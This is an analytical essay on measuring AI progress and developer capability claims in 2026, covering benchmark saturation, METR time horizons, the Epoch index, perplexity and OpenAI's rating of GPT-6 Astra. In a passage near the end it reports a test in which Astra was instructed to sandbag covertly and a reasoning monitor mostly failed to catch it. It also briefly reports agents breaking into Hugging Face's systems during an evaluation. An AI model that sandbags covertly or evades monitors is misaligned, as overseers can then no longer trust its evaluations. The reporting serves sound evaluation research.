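$$\sqrt{\frac{0.94 \times 0.06}{200} + \frac{0.96 \times 0.04}{200}} \approx 0.022$$

or 2.2 percentage points. The gap would have to be about 4.3 points to be significant at the usual 95% level, and it is only 2. Comparing the models question by question can be more sensitive, but it doesn't help enough here. In the most favourable case, the better model gets everything right that the other does, plus four more. Two equally good models that disagreed on four questions would produce a split that one-sided one time in eight. To detect a difference of two points with the simpler method,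 the test would need a little over 900 questions.

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when it can't reliably distinguish the top models and those models are close to the highest score that seems achievable. If the models are tied but not close to that score, they call the benchmark stagnated. The tie might then reflect a real weakness the models share, or a noisy or faulty test.

Their saturation index compares the best score, $s_1$, with the fifth best, $s_5$:

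$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{n^{\alpha}}}}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of test items and $\alpha$ controls how much the size of the test matters. The index $S$ is close to 1 when the top five are almost tied, and falls towards 0 as they spread out. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.5 to keep a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results. With this setting, a 200-question test counts as if it had about 14 questions.

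If 96% and 94% are the best and fifth-best scores on the 200-question test, the index is 0.94, which the researchers class as very high saturation. With $\alpha = 1$, the ordinary statistical calculation, the index falls to 0.43, which is moderate. In the researchers' own checks, changing $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 1 left the ranking of benchmarks mostly intact (correlation 0.92), but only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same category. The index is therefore better for ranking benchmarks than for deciding whether two particular models differ.

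With the default settings, 29 of the 60 benchmarks they studied had high or very high saturation. That supports the claim that saturation is common, but the exact number depends heavily on the choice of $\alpha$. The index also doesn't test the second half of their definition. It treats the best score so far as the limit, so five models tied at 40% would get a high index even though most questions remained unsolved.

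The proportion of benchmarks that were saturated rose from 43% among those less than two years old to 55% among those more than five years old, although the trend wasn't statistically significant. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because the formula gives a lower index for a larger $n$ whenever the scores differ at all.

Keeping the test questions private made no clear difference to saturation, but the study included only eight private benchmarks, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It makes sense that secrecy wouldn't prevent saturation, because models can still get better at the questions even when they can't memorise the answers.

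### Where METR's task suite runs out

A time horizon has no maximum score, so saturation shows up as uncertainty in the estimate. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that METR needs both tasks a model can do and tasks it can't to place the model's ability between them. Once a model solves some of the hardest tasks, METR has little evidence about how much more the model can do.

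Claude Mythos Preview reached this point in March 2026. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR estimated the model's time horizon as "at least 16 hours", with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks are designed to take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, and none takes more than 30 hours.

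If a model can solve three of those five tasks, and they are a random sample of tasks of that length, the 95% interval for its true success rate runs from about 15% to 95%. To place a 50% time horizon, METR has to know whether the success rate at a given length is above or below one half, and five tasks are too few to tell. Running each task more times would help less than adding new ones, because a model often succeeds or fails consistently on the same task.

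"At least 16 hours" mainly reflects the point beyond which METR doesn't trust its suite. The confidence interval goes down to 8.5 hours, so the true figure could well be lower, and the phrase shouldn't be read as a guaranteed minimum.

The lengths of the longest tasks are uncertain. METR had measured human completion times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or longer, and used estimates for the rest. METR found that about 80% of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The tasks that appear longest are more likely to have overestimated lengths, which probably makes the best models' horizons too high. When METR capped every task at eight hours to see how much this mattered, recent models' 50% horizons fell by 10–15%.

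The shape of the fitted logistic curve can matter even more. METR took Opus 4.6's results and changed every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success. This made the model's record strictly better, but its 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without failures on very easy tasks, the curve can be steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length. When a model's horizon is close to the length of the suite's longest tasks, the estimate therefore depends partly on how the model handles tasks that take a few minutes.

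An evaluator can estimate in advance where a suite will stop being useful. In its November 2025 report, METR constructed a composite agent that matched the best real agent's performance on each task. On METR's suite, which then had 170 tasks, this agent had a time horizon of about 10 hours, or about 15 and a half hours without the seven problematic tasks. Its score is inflated because it combines every agent's lucky runs and may include some cheating. But it gave METR a rough estimate of the longest time horizon the suite could measure, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at under three hours, was still well below that limit.

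METR has since moved towards harder tasks. Its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 used only five tasks, including a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR (2026) used them to help judge whether the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research. That judgment is closer to the safety question than a time horizon.

In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated and broadened METR's measurements. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of the new tasks, models had to design AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and the researchers considered none of them useful. With human judges, there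 is no scoring program for a model to exploit, but each run takes longer to assess and the result depends on the judges' standards.

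## Testing whether progress has reached a plateau

A saturated test can make steady progress look like a plateau, so an analyst who suspects a real one should start with a measure on which the best models still have room to improve. The analyst should then fit a trend to the earlier results and write down, before new results arrive, how large a shortfall from that trend, over how long a period, would count as a plateau. If the shortfall appears, the analyst still has to check whether other measures show it too and whether developers have stronger unreleased models.

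Evaluators have to choose the criterion for a plateau before they see the results, because some measure is nearly always flat. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, set a record with a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. But its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. An evaluator who chose the measure after seeing these results could have reported either progress or a plateau.

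### Joining many benchmarks on one scale

A single benchmark rarely lasts long enough to show a trend. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many of them by estimating each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty at the same time. It assumes that the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ follows an S-shaped curve:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

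Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ measures how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Epoch AI chooses the values that best fit all the scores it has. The models don't all need scores on the same benchmarks, as long as enough of them have scores on several.

Suppose $\alpha_b$ is 0.2 for two benchmarks, one old and one new. On the old one, model A scores 50% and model B scores 88%, which puts B about 10 points ahead on the capability scale. On the new one, B scores 50% and model C scores 88%, which puts C about 10 points ahead of B. Because B took both tests, the two leads can be added, which puts C about 20 points ahead of A. The old benchmark alone couldn't measure that lead with any precision, because C would score about 98% on it, too close to the top.

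Epoch sets the scale by fixing the scores of two reference models, with GPT-5 at 150, so a point has meaning only in comparisons. Epoch estimates that the best score has recently risen by about 14 to 15 points a year. GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, 17 points more than GPT-5 had scored 13 months earlier, a rate of about 16 points a year. The best score has since reached 173, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5 mini*, a page that compares that model with others. At the recent rate, a six-point gain would take about five months.

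These figures show no plateau, but the index is becoming less precise for the strongest models as benchmarks saturate. The same page lists best scores of 100% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 99% on ARC-AGI-1 and 96% on ARC-AGI-2.

The confidence intervals that Epoch AI publishes are consistent with this. The interval extends 4 points above the estimate for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, 6 points above for GPT-5, and 9 points above for GPT-5.5 Pro, from April 2026. The distance below the estimate grows much less, from about 2 points to 3. Unless Epoch keeps adding harder benchmarks, the index could miss part of a real advance.

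### How long a plateau takes to show

The interval for GPT-5.5 Pro is about 12 points wide, which corresponds to a standard error of roughly 3 points. If the errors are independent, the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of about 4.2 points and must exceed about 8.3 points to be significant at the 95% level. At 14.5 points a year, the best score takes about seven months to rise that far.

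An observer who sees no gain for three months has learned very little, because the old trend predicts a gain of only 3.6 points in that time, which is well within the error. It would take about seven months to distinguish a complete standstill from the old trend, and about 14 to distinguish a halving of the rate. A real analysis would use more than two models and might detect either change somewhat sooner, but not within three months.

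Whether progress appears to have slowed also depends on which models are compared, because frequent releases between two major versions make the last step look small. GPT-5 scored only 2.9 points higher than o3, which OpenAI had released less than four months earlier, while the trend would have predicted a gain of about 4.5. But GPT-5 scored about 24 points higher than GPT-4. Epoch AI compared the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 with the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, using benchmarks that were prominent at the time of each, and found dramatic gains in both.

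### Doubling times

METR summarises the trend in its time horizons as a doubling time. When METR revised its task suite in January 2026, the doubling times changed as well:

| Models released since | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite | Growth per year, new suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

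(For models from before 2023, METR reused the old estimates in both columns.)

Some of the difference between the two suites comes from the revision itself rather than faster progress. The revision lowered the time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which makes the trend line steeper even though the models are the same. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

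The starting year matters even more. An analyst who takes the 89-day doubling time as normal will see a sharp slowdown if progress returns to the 196-day rate, though time horizons would still more than triple every year. The criterion for a plateau should therefore include a baseline, preferably one covering a long period.

Time horizon estimates above 16 hours are too imprecise to show whether progress has reached a plateau. The interval for Claude Mythos Preview, 8.5 to 55 hours, covers 2.7 doublings, or nearly eight months of progress at one doubling every 89 days. The longer tasks METR added in November may help.

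### Counting changes of lead

A cruder test is to check how long a leaderboard goes without a new leader. GPT-4 topped the ECI for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, so a long spell without a new leader would be unusual.

Suppose the lead changed 17 times in 28 months, which is roughly the pace since GPT-4 lost first place. That is one change every 1.65 months. If changes came at random at a constant rate, the chance of none in a given six months would be

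$$e^{-6/1.65} \approx 0.026$$

or about 3%. This looks like good evidence of a slowdown, but it depends on several weak assumptions.

Seventeen changes are too few to estimate the rate precisely. A 95% interval for the expected number in 28 months runs from about 10 to 27, so the chance of six months without a change could be from 0.3% to 12%. The calculation also assumes that the six-month period was chosen in advance. Someone who watched the leaderboard for two years would have roughly a one-in-four chance of seeing a six-month gap at some point, even with no slowdown.

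Releases also come in clusters. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex came out on the same day in February 2026, and both scored higher than any earlier model. If changes of lead generally came in pairs, there would have been only eight or nine independent events in the 28 months, and the chance of a half-year with no change of lead would rise to about 16%.

Counting the models that have taken the lead doesn't show how far ahead each one was. GPT-5 Pro counts as a new leader, but it overtook GPT-5 by only half a point, far less than the error in either score. A very large advance can keep one model on top for a long time, which lowers the count. Epoch finds that the best score rose faster after April 2024 than before, even though GPT-4's year in the lead might have looked like the start of a plateau.

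A public leaderboard also excludes models that developers keep to themselves. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models by October 2026, known in METR's report as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. A company that withholds models like these can continue to make progress internally after its public progress stops.

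Unlike a delayed release, a pause in training can slow the technology itself. But if developers slow down by choice, as Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei urged in September, the slowdown provides little evidence about technical limits, and they can speed up again. Analysts would learn more from the dates when training runs finished, if they could get them, than from release dates.

### The case for a slowdown

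Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has written a series on AI and compute, expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 discussion of the series on the Effective Altruism Forum. His argument is based on the cost of computing power. Developers have recently made large gains by spending more on reinforcement learning, which trains models through trial and error, and on longer reasoning when people use the models. Spending on both started low, and it can't keep growing as fast once it takes up a large share of the budget.

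In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), technologist and author Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's scores on real research tasks as flat. If he is right, models have improved on benchmarks without becoming much better at the work that would speed up AI development. But the evidence is a single series of scores from one developer, and scores can also stay flat because the tasks are broken or the harness limits the models' performance.

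There are also reasons to doubt that progress sped up in the first half of 2026. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Claude Mythos Preview is a single data point and that an unusually large increase in training compute might explain its jump in capability. If so, Anthropic might not be able to repeat it.

### The case against

The strongest evidence that progress hasn't slowed comes from inside Anthropic. In November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based on about 11 weeks of work with the company's internal data. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the report at length. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

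METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch index and compared its slope before and after October 2025. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that progress has sped up by a factor of around two, but it wouldn't be surprised if the factor were 1.3 or 3.

Mowshowitz grants that someone looking only at public models could see a one-time jump at Mythos and otherwise the same pace as before. That reading no longer fits when unreleased internal models are included.

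METR also gives reasons the estimate might be too high. As Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, the index favours tasks that are easy to check, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate were 25% higher than the measured baseline, the acceleration would fall from 1.9 to about 1.5. Outsiders can't examine much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

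METR attributes around 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, though with a lot of uncertainty. It thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, but is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

METR's finding refutes Ord less directly than it may seem to, because it is about the extra speed, while Ord's argument is also about the ordinary growth in compute that supported the old rate. Suppose compute growth supplied half of the old rate and then stopped completely. If AI's contribution stayed the same, Anthropic's pace would fall from 1.9 to 1.4 times the old rate, which would be a noticeable slowdown but not a plateau. The drop could be larger, since AI researchers need compute for their experiments too.

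METR looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, data and compute, and saw no evidence of any that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But its view of these bottlenecks changed several times during the work, and it isn't confident in this conclusion. Ord's forecast covers much of the same period. If the ECI's rate did halve in January 2027, the earlier calculation suggests the change wouldn't show clearly until about March 2028.

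The case against a plateau in 2026 is much better supported than the case for one. Ord offers a forecast and Naam offers one flat series, while the Epoch index and METR's internal data both show continued progress. It is less clear whether progress has accelerated across the industry, because METR's study covers only Anthropic.

### What outsiders need from inside a company

*When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University technology policy centre CSET, notes that developers often use new models for their own research before releasing them. Public scores may therefore lag behind the capabilities of the models that matter most for the pace of research.

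METR has proposed that developers let it analyse how much AI automation speeds up the growth of capabilities inside the company. For this kind of analysis at Anthropic, METR received benchmark scores for internal models, historical data on algorithmic efficiency, and figures on training compute, headcount and spending on AI agents. It also held about 15 interviews with key staff. Benchmark scores can show that progress has sped up or slowed down, but an evaluator needs the other information to work out why.

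Staff estimates can't replace these records. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees using the most capable internal model estimated that they were, on average, around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence. Respondents put little effort into their answers, and a faster researcher doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

Self-reports have proved inaccurate in METR's own experiments. In an early 2025 trial, open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. METR (2026) later found that returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI and new recruits 4% less, but neither result was statistically distinguishable from no effect. The true speed-up may be higher, because the later trial tended to lose the developers and tasks that would benefit most from AI.

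The amount of code engineers merge is also an unreliable measure of progress. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) used several economic models to estimate what the figure implies for research. If a line of code is as useful as it was before 2025, every model he tried gives a more than twofold increase in a researcher's effective output from coding agents alone. Others at METR disagree. The assumption about usefulness is doubtful because agents can write a lot of code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand.

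*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), takes a more systematic approach. It argues that benchmarks mainly cover software engineering, and that better scores may not mean that real research teams are more productive. It proposes using several metrics together because each has its own weaknesses.

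One metric that would help explain a change of pace is the capital share, the proportion of research spending that goes on things like computing rather than people. If AI takes over work from researchers, that share should rise, though it could also rise because chips cost more. Researcher headcount and how a company divides its compute between activities help to distinguish these two causes. Randomised trials that compare people and AI on research tasks are more informative than surveys, but take far more effort.

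Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could report sensitive figures to governments in confidence, perhaps for publication as industry-wide totals. That would protect trade secrets, but a total could hide a sharp acceleration at one company behind slower growth at the others. Yearly figures from each company would be more useful for testing whether there is a plateau, even if only a regulator or auditor could see them.

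No outside study of OpenAI yet matches METR's work at Anthropic. OpenAI signed its first agreements with embedded evaluators on 16 November, but the two assessments it plans with METR cover alignment and monitoring (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Neither will measure how fast OpenAI's models are improving.

### OpenAI's perplexity data

OpenAI has, however, published a long series of internal figures. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released them on 22 November 2026 in a post called "Perplexity and Intelligence", according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). The figures cover base models, which have been trained to predict text but haven't yet had the further training that makes them useful assistants.

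Perplexity measures how well a model predicts each token from those before it. For a text of $N$ tokens, the log-perplexity is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. OpenAI calculates it on a fixed snapshot of company code that it keeps out of training, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports.

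GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model about 0.76. If these figures use natural logarithms, as the formula does, the typical probability (geometric mean) that the models gave to the correct token rose from 37% to 40% to 47%. Pachocki says that OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking answers to open mathematics problems at about 0.76.

Perplexity can stay nearly flat while capabilities improve. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz points out that perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. Over the same period, the ECI rose by about 28 points. Someone who had only the perplexity data would have concluded that progress had stopped, when OpenAI was getting large gains from later training and from reasoning models.

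The series then improved quickly from GPT-5.3 onwards. OpenAI says in a footnote to its post that the curve steepened sharply in 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. OpenAI attributes this mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation. METR attributes a much larger role to AI at Anthropic, but both accounts could be right, because they cover different companies and measures.

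Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and OpenAI concedes that the held-out dataset is small. A change of tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, could also distort the series. GPT-4o introduced a new tokenizer, and OpenAI may not have corrected for this. If a new tokenizer divides the same code into 5% fewer tokens, a model that predicts the code equally well overall will have a log-perplexity about 5% higher, for example 0.96 instead of 0.91. That increase is more than half the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so a new tokenizer could hide real progress.

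A better measure for comparing models with different tokenizers is bits per byte, which divides the total prediction error by the length of the text in bytes:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{N_{\text{tokens}} \times L}{N_{\text{bytes}} \times \ln 2}$$

Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, has suggested that companies may need to report this figure. Microsoft could already compare its models directly with OpenAI's because it has OpenAI's test set and uses the same tokenizer. Its MAI-2 base model scored 0.819, which Suleyman says is close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Most other developers would also need a shared test set. One company's code is a poor choice if its models wrote some of it, because later models from the same family might predict that part unusually well.

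Even if perplexity is measured perfectly, a flattening curve may not mean that capabilities have reached a plateau. Part of any text is unpredictable, so perplexity has a lowest achievable value, and OpenAI says nobody knows what it is. The curve must flatten as models approach that value, even if small improvements in prediction still bring large gains in what the models can do.

Perplexity data are most useful alongside public scores and internal release records. If public scores stall while the perplexity of unreleased models keeps falling, the developer is probably withholding progress or having trouble turning better base models into better products. If both stall, a plateau becomes more likely, but the analyst still has to rule out gains from later training, which perplexity did not reflect between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

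## What developers certify about their own models

Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's perplexity figures because they come from the company's internal code (InfoCom, *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη*, 2026). Readers face much the same problem when a developer declares whether its model has reached a capability threshold, because the developer sets the threshold, runs most of the tests and decides what the results mean.

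### From threshold to system card

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It addresses risks of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing risk of such harm, so OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of threat, so OpenAI also requires safeguards during development.

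The process starts with automated tests of skills related to the dangerous capability. OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" for each test in advance, a score at which the model may have reached the capability threshold. Staff compile the results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders. The group weighs the scores along with other evidence, including how sound the tests were. It can conclude that the model has crossed the capability threshold or that it hasn't, or ask for more research, such as expert testing or a laboratory study.

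The group then recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions. The people who make the final decision are therefore also responsible for the company's revenue. OpenAI publishes the results for major releases, usually in a system card, but may redact or summarise them. OpenAI (2026) has since published a second framework that relates these practices to new laws in California and the EU, but the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation.

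Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also tie safeguards to capability thresholds. Anthropic publishes its conclusions in system cards and separate risk reports. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, which don't correspond to OpenAI's Critical level. Its early-warning tests are meant to raise an alert before a model reaches one of these thresholds, so an alert doesn't necessarily mean the model has reached it.

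### Four wordings for one model

OpenAI has described GPT-6 Astra's capabilities in four ways that are easy to confuse. In August 2026, it said that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, states that Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity but had not reached High in AI self-improvement, and that OpenAI was treating it as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution.

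"Reached" is a positive claim, and the best evidence for it is a genuine success at what the threshold describes.

"Treated as reached" means that the developer applies the safeguards without claiming that the capability is there. It needs only credible signs that the model might have it. For Astra, the signs came from four tests of laboratory knowledge, with thresholds based on how well experts do:

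| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on know-how | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts three of the four tests as above the threshold, but that count depends on how it treats refusals. On the 60 questions about hands-on know-how, the scores amount to 38 correct answers, 16 refusals or evasions and 6 errors. Astra passes only if it could have correctly answered at least 10 of the 16 questions it declined. OpenAI also thinks the last two tests in the table may be saturated, which leaves one clear pass and one clear fail.

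These tests also don't show that a novice could make a weapon with Astra's help, which is what the threshold is about. OpenAI says that laboratory studies may eventually change its conclusion. "Precaution" is the right word for this evidence, but OpenAI doesn't use it consistently. The summary at the start of the same chapter lists Astra as reaching High in biology and chemistry without calling this a precaution, so anyone who quotes only the summary will present it as a finding.

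"Cannot rule out" is the weakest claim. A developer could truthfully say it about a model it had never tested, so the phrase is informative only alongside results close enough to the threshold to undermine the usual argument that the model falls below it.

A finding of "not reached" needs the most evidence, because the developer has to show that the failures come from the model's limits and not the test setup. OpenAI checked Astra for Critical capability in biology, which includes helping an expert create a highly dangerous new threat. It used four tests of skills related to biological design, three of them built on unpublished laboratory data. On at least three of the four, it also tested versions of the model trained not to refuse. Astra fell short on all four. For example, its best score at predicting how well newly characterised bat coronaviruses enter cells was 0.45, against a threshold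 of 0.75.

That is a wide margin if the threshold is in the right place. OpenAI admits that setting thresholds for the three new tests was difficult and that it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

The case that Astra falls short of High in self-improvement is less direct. A model reaches High if its help, measured against how OpenAI's researchers worked in 2024, is equivalent to giving each of them a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant. In OpenAI's debugging test, Astra solved 32 of 41 real problems from the company's experiments, which was below the indicative threshold. Each problem had taken experienced researchers hours or days. But a human assistant would miss some bugs too, and none of the five tests in this part of the card measures how much researchers gain from using the model.

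Sandbagging could undermine any "not reached" verdict on Astra. OpenAI told the model to underperform and to hide that it was doing so. On multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, a monitor reading Astra's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a set of coding tasks, the monitor caught none of Astra's sandbagging. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch covert sandbagging if Astra tried it.

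Astra hid its underperformance on OpenAI's instructions, so these results don't show that it held back in the real evaluations. Still, they cast doubt on a safeguard that a "not reached" finding relies on. The Preparedness Framework calls for elicitation that overcomes sandbagging, or a conservative upper bound on what the model could have scored. Counting refusals as successes gives such a bound for refusals, but it doesn't correct for deliberately wrong answers.

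### How Astra became Critical

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out Critical capability. It based this on expert assessments and a few days of internal evaluations, and gave no scores.

A model meets the Critical threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention. It also meets the threshold if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

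The choice of wording had practical consequences. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI is to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that this version didn't contain such a standard. For models only forecast to reach Critical, the framework asks for extra safeguards during development but not a halt.

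In August OpenAI paused work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements and allowed the rest to continue. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) formally named the model Critical on 1 September, by which time the company judged the safeguards sufficient for release. It began releasing Astra two days later. The 25-day gap may simply reflect how long the testing took, but during that time the wording "cannot rule out" kept the framework's strictest rule from applying.

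The evidence for the September finding is much more specific. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws in V8, a widely used JavaScript engine, into working exploits. OpenAI suspected contamination, with good reason, since on one task Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that. OpenAI therefore built a new set of 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on these, and also used two previously unknown flaws.

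OpenAI's experts also gave Astra source code, standard research tools and a goal, and let it use up to 64 subagents. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but weren't allowed to offer ideas or steer the research. Astra broke into a browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this browser build lacked some of the protections in the official release, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

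These are strong results, and the check on the browser build makes the first one more convincing. But the threshold requires "many" hardened systems, and the expert-led tests covered one browser and one operating system. Irregular, which tested Astra separately, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI had to judge that the successes would generalise. That judgement is plausible given Astra's results on other software, but a developer determined to avoid the label could have argued that the evidence was insufficient.

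### What Anthropic ruled out for Claude Opus 5.5

In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reports that the model has reached CB-1, which concerns help with known chemical or biological weapons, but not CB-2, which concerns novel and potentially far more destructive ones. Anthropic also found no sustained AI-driven twofold acceleration of its research.

Both companies therefore treat a leading model as having reached the level for help with known weapons, but not the level for help with novel ones. Anthropic's wording on the lower level is stronger, because OpenAI says only that it is treating Astra as having reached it. For novel weapons, both companies infer a limit on what a model could help someone do from its failures on related tasks.

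The statement about acceleration has three qualifications, and each allows it to be true despite a real speed-up. A speed-up of 1.8 times would be less than twofold. A doubling that lasted only a few weeks wouldn't be sustained. Progress could also double with only part of the increase coming from AI and the rest from more staff or computing power.

The five research tasks METR gave Opus 5.5 can't show how fast Anthropic is progressing. To show that, Anthropic needs a measure of progress, a baseline and a way to separate AI's contribution from other causes.

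Detecting a doubling in the pace of progress also takes time. A doubling changes the pace by as much as a complete standstill would, so either would take about seven months to become clear on the Epoch index. Anthropic may be able to detect one sooner because it can use internal models and more detailed records. Even so, failing to find a recent doubling is weak evidence that none has begun. METR's later assessment doesn't necessarily contradict the card, since if overall progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the AI-driven factor is 1.8, which is less than a doubling.

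### Incentives in both directions

High scores on ordinary benchmarks help sell a model, so its developer has a reason to report them. But a finding of dangerous capability brings costs, which gives the developer a reason to want results below the threshold.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, estimated that monitoring took roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. It also said that many Astra workloads were still on hold while staff moved them to more secure systems. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported a two-week pause in some training and a longer hold on OpenAI's largest planned run.

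The finding about Astra prompted only some of these measures. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. That incident led to the two-week pause and much of the monitoring. The possible Critical rating led to monitoring for every use of Astra with tools and the strictest security requirements for work on the model.

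Astra's safeguards can also interrupt customers' legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Under the standard safeguards, Astra completes 2.4% of requests for exploits that prove a flaw is real, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's access programme for vetted defenders. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated only High, completed 5% under its standard safeguards, so most of this restriction came before the Critical rating.

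In cybersecurity, developers can sell the same capability that makes a model dangerous. In November OpenAI gave a few vetted customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, which it designed to find security flaws and turn them into attacks. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI rated the model Critical and said its researchers had used it to find 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla classed as high severity. A Critical rating may well make the model more attractive to companies that want their own software tested.

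OpenAI has more than once rated a model higher than the evidence required, so developers don't always try to stay below their thresholds. In December 2025 it began planning as though new models could pose a High risk (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk*). It first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and Astra's rating in biology is also a precaution.

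These cases are evidence, though not very strong evidence, that developers do not simply hide their models' dangers. OpenAI had already built its High safeguards for biology for earlier models, so applying them to Astra as a precaution took relatively little effort. The Critical rating in cybersecurity is better evidence of candour, because it required new safeguards and OpenAI had some room to argue against it. However, the rating came less than two months after the Hugging Face break-in, when a claim that OpenAI's next model posed no new danger would have been hard to defend.

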